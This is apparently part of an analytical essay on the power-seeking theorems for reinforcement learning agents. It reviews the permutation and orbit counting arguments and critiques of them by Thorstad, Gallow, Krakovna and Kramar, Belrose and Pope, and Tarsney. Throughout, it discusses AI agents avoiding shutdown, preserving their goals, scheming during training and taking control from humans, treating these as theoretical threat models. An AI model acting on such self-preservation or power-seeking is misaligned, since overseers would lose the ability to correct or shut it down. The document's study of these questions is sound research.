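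It also has to assume that rewards can vary separately across the states on the list. The encoding limits which states can receive different rewards, but a reward function may assign the same reward to most of the states it could distinguish. A cleaning robot with a camera may have a separate state for every possible image. A reward for clean floors gives the same number to a huge set of those images, and swapping rewards between individual images would produce functions that no designer would write. Turner acknowledges the general problem in another post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, which lists as one limitation that the theorems don't account for how people express reward functions in practice.

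### When similar states must share a reward

Suppose the nine arm positions in the earlier robot example must all have the same reward. For example, each could have a reward of 5, while the three rooms have rewards of 1, 7 and 9. The table compares three rules for rearranging these rewards while keeping Start's reward fixed.

| What the rule permits | Reward functions | Shutdown best | Staying on best |
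|---|---|---|---|
| Any permutation of the twelve rewards | 1,320 | 990 | 330 |
| Only permutations that keep the nine positions equal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Permuting four values, with one value for all nine positions | 24 | 6 | 18 |

Shutdown wins 75%, 0% or 25% of the reward functions, depending on the rule. The swapping argument fails under the second rule because that rule prevents any exchange between shutdown and the rooms, although it may look like the natural way to impose the requirement. The nine 5s can't fit into one room, so they have to stay at shutdown. If shutdown had started with 9 and the rooms with 1, 5 and 7, shutdown would have won all six reward functions.

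The third rule restores it by treating the nine positions as one state. Some of the reward functions it produces are outside the original orbit, because they have nine 7s or nine 9s where the original had nine 5s. So a factor of three in favour of staying on depends on the further choice to permute the values of groups of states. If the three rooms must also share one reward, only two values are left to permute, and shutdown is optimal for half of the resulting reward functions.

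Similar states don't need exactly equal rewards for this to matter. Suppose the three rooms' rewards and one common reward for shutdown are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the best arm position adds 0.01 to the common reward. Shutdown is then best with probability 26%, compared with 75% if the nine arm positions had independent rewards. This supports the second response to Dreamland, since nearly equal rewards remove almost all the advantage of having many states.

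States on opposite sides of the choice can also share a reward. If the lamp robot's reward depends only on the lamps, each lamp pattern has the same reward whether the robot is on or off. Setting the lamps and then shutting down therefore always ties with setting them and staying on, so no reward function of this kind makes either option strictly better.

When rewards are built from features, there may be no way to permute the feature values that swaps the reward for shutdown with that of another outcome. Suppose a robot that stays on can end up with either coal or iron, while one that shuts down has neither and gets 0. If one material is worth 3 and the other 2, staying on wins whichever is worth more, and if they are worth −3 and −2, shutting down wins both ways. If we could permute the rewards of the three outcomes directly, staying on would win in at least two-thirds of the untied cases.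 But permuting the values of coal and iron never changes the 0 for having neither, so neither option wins a majority in every orbit.

### Rewards for whole histories

So far, we have attached each reward to a state. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner observes that the theorems don't require this. They apply whenever an agent compares finite sets of lotteries over outcomes, gives each outcome a number and maximises the expected value. An outcome can be the agent's full sequence of observations or its full sequence of actions.

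A small example shows how much the choice of description matters. At each of ten steps, an agent presses a black or white key, and a screen shows which one it pressed. But if the first key is black, the screen goes dark and stays dark. The agent can keep pressing keys, but they have no effect. The table shows how many different outcomes can follow each first move, and how often white is best if every outcome has a different reward.

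| What the reward is attached to | Outcomes after black | Outcomes after white | White is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last thing on the screen | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Everything the screen showed | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The whole sequence of keys | 512 | 512 | 50% |

In the last row, the two sides have equally many strict wins in every orbit, including those with repeated rewards. Each sequence that begins with black has a partner that begins with white and continues in the same way. Swapping the rewards within every pair reverses every strict win.

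Turner's example uses a much larger space of outcomes. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it effectively dies, because nothing it does afterwards affects what it observes. Only one observation history follows death, while 10¹⁹⁶ follow flipping the second pixel. The factor-of-k result then implies that, in every orbit, dying is strictly better for at most about one function in 10¹⁹⁶. Losing most of its control is nearly as bad by this measure. If a first move leaves the agent with only two effective actions per step, 2⁴⁹ histories remain, and roughly 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set fit among the histories that follow flipping the second pixel.

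The advantage disappears when the reward can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, by the same pairing as in the example with keys. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour will then tend to look like "random twitching". His argument covers only deterministic environments, and he expects but doesn't prove that stochastic ones show no interesting tendency either.

He also compares observation histories with state rewards in a version with only four pixels. Surviving leads to 4⁴⁹ histories, about 3 × 10²⁹. If the reward is instead a long-run average that depends only on the final image, he counts 16 images that the agent can reach alive and one that it reaches by dying, so survival is optimal in at least 16/17 of cases. The 16 should be 8, which lowers the guarantee to 8/9. Every action flips exactly one pixel, so the number of actions fixes whether the final number of white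 pixels is odd or even, and the agent can reach only half the images. He describes the tendency to survive as strong for observation histories, moderate for state-based rewards and absent for histories that include actions.

On this basis, Turner suggests that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner. This relies on drawing each history's utility separately, which a designer who scores histories by a few features would not do.

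Letting the reward depend on actions wouldn't necessarily prevent power-seeking, because many reward functions over sequences of actions ignore the actions, or ignore those that have no effect. In the example with keys, a reward function that depends only on the screen must give all 512 sequences that begin with black the same reward. Treating those sequences as a single outcome turns the last row of the table into the second. Like treating nine arm positions as one Off state, this requires a reason to think that the agent won't care about the differences.

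Attaching rewards to states doesn't always avoid the problem, because a state can contain a record of the past. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, equally many final states follow each first move, so the count again favors no first move. Turner notes that this is basically the situation in any fully observable world with time-reversible dynamics, where the present state determines the past. An objection quoted in *MDPs are not subjective* relies on the same idea. If the states are rewritten as a tree with the same number of branches at every point, all states have equal POWER.

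For shutdown to lead to as many final states as staying on, the record has to keep capturing the agent's choices after shutdown, which an ordinary record would not do. A security camera pointed at a robot that is off films the same motionless machine whatever its controller might have chosen, so only one recording can follow shutdown, while many can follow staying on. But if shutdown only disconnects the controller from the robot's body, and the controller goes on making choices that leave a trace somewhere, shutdown and staying on lead to equally many final states. The disconnected controller is then in much the same position as an agent in Dreamland.

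## Does a majority of permutations make power-seeking probable?

We can't tell how likely each reward function is by counting them. In the three-ending Pac-Man game, survival is best for four of the six ways to arrange the rewards 10, 5 and 0. If a designer rolls a die to choose among the six, survival is best with probability two-thirds. If the designer nearly always assigns the 10 to death, death is usually best, even though survival is still best for four of the six arrangements.

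### When every permutation is equally likely

The die roll gives an exchangeable distribution, which is a probability distribution over reward functions that stays the same when we permute the states. Under such a distribution all members of an orbit are equally likely, so a share of the orbit is also a probability. If B has at least k times as many strict wins as A in every orbit, then B is at least k times as likely as A to be strictly better. (With continuous rewards, each single reward function has probability zero. But if we learn the list of rewards without learning which state has which, every order is equally likely, and the same conclusion follows.)

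A distribution is exchangeable exactly when it is the only member of its orbit. An inequality that holds for most distributions in every orbit must therefore hold for every exchangeable distribution. Turner and colleagues note this in Lemma B.3 and give independent, identically distributed rewards as an example. The rewards don't have to be independent. In the die roll they depend on each other, because if the ghost has the 10, neither fruit can have it.

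Ties can take up much of the probability. Suppose we put a single reward of 1 in one of the eight states at random. Staying on is strictly better for four of the placements, shutting down is strictly better for one, and the two tie for the other three. The odds for staying on are therefore four to one if we leave out ties, but the probability that it is strictly better is only one half.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. It implies that Off is exactly as likely as any other state to have the highest reward, which is probably false if the designer has thought about shutdown at all.

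### When some permutations are likelier than others

A weaker assumption still gives a guarantee. Suppose that no member of an orbit is more than c times as likely as any other, and let p be the probability of the least likely member. If A has a wins in the orbit and B has b, with b ≥ ka, then

P(A wins) ≤ a × cp and P(B wins) ≥ b × p ≥ ka × p.

Dividing the second by the first gives

P(B wins) / P(A wins) ≥ k/c.

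If the same c works for every orbit, the bound also holds overall. Leaving ties aside, B wins with probability at least k/(k + c).

| c | k = 3 | k = 999 | k = 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 23% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | just under 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | just under 50% |

The guaranteed probability exceeds one half only when k is larger than c. With three rooms and one Off state, a tenfold difference in likelihood can push the probability that staying on is best below one half. The bound is exact if all the rewards differ and each arrangement with the top reward in Off is ten times as likely as each of the others. Staying on is then best with probability 3/13, or 23%.

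The bound holds if, for each reward function that favours A, each of its k swapped versions is at least 1/c times as likely. We don't have to compare every pair of members, because the k swapped versions are all different and all favour B, so we can add their probabilities. For shutdown, the question is how much less likely a reward function becomes when we swap the rewards of Off and some other outcome. The theorems don't answer this, because it depends on how people and training processes arrive at rewards.

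Turner and colleagues explain in a footnote that their definition of "most" counts every member of an orbit once, although in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They write in their discussion that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when their conditions hold. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

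(An appeal to missing information also needs an agreed list of states, as in the case of the robot with nine arm positions.)

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad argues that facts about permuted values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from what other arrangements of those values would favour. His example is the list of rewards on the eight states that gives Off a 3 and favours shutdown. Only 321 of its 1,680 permutations make shutdown the single best choice, but the agent with the original list still shuts down.

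He considers the argument he thinks most naturally makes the count relevant. An agent that favours shutdown may be lucky, because with slightly different design or training it could easily have had one of the permuted lists. If so, we should expect many agents trained in similar ways to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He finds it implausible that with other genes and another upbringing he could easily have valued them at −100 and 1. Some people may have such values, but he doesn't think it is mere luck that he isn't one of them. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, creates many more permutations in which a crime is best, but it hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

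Thorstad describes the theorems as claims about most *involutions* of an agent's values, but "most" is defined over all permutations, including in his own formal statement. His four outcomes have 24 permutations, and 18 of them, or three-quarters, make a crime best whichever values we start from. The outcomes have ten involutions, including the one that moves nothing. Six of these make a crime best if we start from his actual values, and eight do if we start from values that favour robbery. His objection works equally well with either count, because it concerns whether the rearranged values could easily have come about.

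Thorstad's example suggests that the bound's c may grow with k. Suppose designers give shutdown the top reward 95% of the time, and otherwise give it to one of k rooms at random. Each room then has a 5%/k chance of the top reward, so c is 19k. With three rooms c is 57, and with 999 rooms it is 18,981. But k/c is 1/19 and staying on is best 5% of the time, no matter how many rooms there are.

### Near misses

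The best reply is that designers can aim for a good reward function and still end up with a bad one. If each additional outcome adds its own chance of a mistake, the number of outcomes matters again.

Suppose designers want Off to be worth 1 more than each of n rooms, but every reward, including Off's, has an independent error, uniform between −1 and 1. The table compares this case with an exchangeable distribution and with the 95% case above.

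| Rooms | Staying on is best: no aim at all | Separate error in each reward | 5% chance of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 26.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 40.9% | 5% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 49.9% | 5% |

The figure in the middle column rises with the number of rooms, since each room is another chance to exceed Off. It never reaches 50%, because Off's error is positive half the time and no room can then match it. Normally distributed errors would have no upper limit, so with enough rooms, staying on would be best almost every time.

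A designer's good intentions don't necessarily cancel the effect of having many outcomes. The strength of that effect depends on whether the errors are separate or come from a common source. In Thorstad's example they have a common source, since a person who has learned not to harm others has the same reason to avoid robbery, blackmail and murder.

A near miss can also favour staying on for reasons unrelated to the count. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for each parcel it delivers but forgets to reward it for switching off when asked. Being off earns 0, so any positive reward for parcels makes staying on better. This mistake is plausible, but the danger comes from the missing reward and would be just as great if there were only one room.

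### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the argument. They assume that the agent learns some reward function, not necessarily the one its designers used, under which everything it does in training is optimal. They call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

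In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit this training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem's setting, the agent meets a state it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to more new states. Training gave the agent no rewards in any of these states, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that we can permute the new states' rewards and the goal will still fit the training. They then swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit forever.

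In this model of shutdown, the agent collects the shutdown reward once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects the reward at every later step. For a state the agent can revisit, the discounted visit count V is the sum of its visits, with later visits given less weight. If the agent reaches the state in one step and stays, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If no rewards are negative, shutting down for a one-time reward of 10 can then be best only if that state's reward is at most 1. After the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives at most 1, while staying gives 10 at each step, for a discounted total of 100.

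The swap works whenever V is above 1. A state that the agent reaches after d steps and then stays in has V = γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, V is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99, for states up to 459 steps away. If n reachable states qualify, each gives a separate swap, and the factor-of-k theorem from Turner and Tadepalli applies with k = n. So, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit make the agent avoid shutdown.

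Because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, the result also applies to cycles that the earlier theorems don't cover. In the earlier Day and Night example, both states qualify at γ = 0.9, so staying on is better than shutdown in at least two-thirds of the untied cases. The bound for staying on can also be far too low. With one room a step away, γ = 0.9 and independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 5%, but the theorem guarantees only that this probability is at most 50%.

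To turn these shares into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. This requires exchangeability only for the rewards of the new states, which is more plausible than exchangeability for all states, because training constrains the rewards of the other states. It also answers part of Thorstad's objection, since an agent could perform perfectly in training whatever rewards the new states have.

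But CoinRun gives reason to doubt the assumption. In the new levels, the agent systematically went to the end, as it had in training. If the rewards of unvisited states were randomly permuted, most compatible goals would reward reaching places unrelated to coins or the ends of levels. Agents carry over what they have learned, and Thorstad expects training on a wider range of environments to reduce the errors they make in doing so.

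Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope later work will relax them. Besides the random choice of goal, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative and that γ is high. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The proof also seems to need the reverse, that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose it could have gone through a door but always went to a coin that gives a reward of 5 at every step. Behind the door, it could shut down for a one-time reward of 10 or stay in a room that gives 0. The agent's choice of the coin fits these rewards if γ is high. If we swap the 10 and the 0, the room gives 10 at every step. An agent with that goal would have gone through the door, so the swapped goal no longer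 fits the training. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because the agent can't move between levels.

### If an agent's desires are random

Thorstad disputes whether the permuted values are likely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what would follow. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same mean.

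Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts (Proposition 3). This is consistent with the theorems about larger sets. Sia is as likely to prefer staying in Off as staying in R1 when comparing just those two, but is less likely to prefer staying in Off to staying in each of L1, R1 and R2.

The assumption that desires are symmetric around the mean matters when an act has several possible results. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome and another leads to either of two others with equal chances. If each outcome is worth 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, the single outcome is strictly better 9.9% of the time and the gamble is strictly better 17.1% of the time. With symmetric desires, each act is equally likely to be strictly better.

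With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value averages several random numbers, so it tends to be closer to the mean and is less likely to be the highest. In one example, two acts have certain outcomes, a third is a fifty-fifty gamble between two other outcomes, and desires follow a normal distribution. The gamble is best with probability 30.4%, and each certain act with probability 34.8%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours gaining resources or technology, because their effects may be hard to predict.

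Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which is close to what the orbit theorems show. In the example, Sia can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for another. If there are five prizes and Sia values them independently, the first is the best one time in five, so Sia waits with probability 80%.

This differs from a bias towards survival, because it can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option or play one round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and a choice of three prizes for surviving. If Sia's desires are normally distributed, the probability that Sia plays is about 72%. The three prizes give the risky option more ways to be best, and random desires don't make death especially bad.

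The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. If Sia keeps them, it can choose either of two prizes later, while new desires would make it take one particular prize. Keeping them is then best two times in three, if all three results have independent and identically distributed values. (Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

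Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. An act can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely overall. For example, a person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

### What does training select?

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Critics of such arguments think training often provides that reason.

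*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a counting argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share our aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith argues that many different goals could lead a system to scheme and still do well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. He concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

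Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, but the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

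This example shows that differences in likelihood can outweigh even a very large majority, which limits what we can conclude from the bound k/c. Training makes the functions that generalise more likely by a factor even larger than the majority, so the majority's size did not help predict the result.

Defenders of counting arguments have two main replies. The first is that the argument needn't weight every goal equally. They can make the weaker claim that many kinds of goal would do well in training and that we don't know enough to rule out the dangerous ones. This version is harder to refute, but without some estimate of the weights it gives only weak evidence. The second reply is that overfitting was a real problem until engineers found ways to avoid it. The fact that networks generalise today doesn't show that the earlier worry was foolish, and nobody has shown that we already have similar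 methods to prevent scheming.

Belrose and Pope dispute a claim about what training produces. The orbit theorems include no such claim, so their essay doesn't refute the theorems, but it does count against treating a share of the orbit as the chance that training will produce a power-seeking agent.

Turner himself has since called the counting arguments in his two papers on power-seeking irrelevant. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving the theorems because he thought reinforcement learning produced agents that try to maximise reward. He writes that, in practice, reward controls how strongly each action changes the network during training.

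Turner thinks a better count would start from the network's parameters. Many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour, and some evidence suggests that training is more likely to find behaviour that more settings produce. We would have to estimate the volume of settings that leads to power-seeking, which he thinks is much harder than estimating the number of functions. He still worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, a danger that doesn't depend on how many goals favour power.

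### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad objects that even if an agent will probably avoid shutdown, this is far from showing that it will try to disempower humanity. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its own goals, and an agent that wants to save whales or help people also benefits from being well placed. Agents also don't pursue everything that would help them. Thorstad has uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

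Turner and colleagues only conjecture that farsighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Taking control from humans might keep more options open, but Gallow points out that it could also remove options, because other agents create many of the choices an agent faces.

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but finds its predictive value limited. In many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the available options. For example, if one option gives control of a harbour and another control of a power station, which is more useful may depend entirely on the goal. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

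If an option has no drawback and lets the agent do everything it could otherwise have done, taking it is at least as good as refusing it under every reward function, so we don't need to count reward functions or know which are likely. Once the option has a drawback, such as the extra step through the Inn, the probabilities matter.
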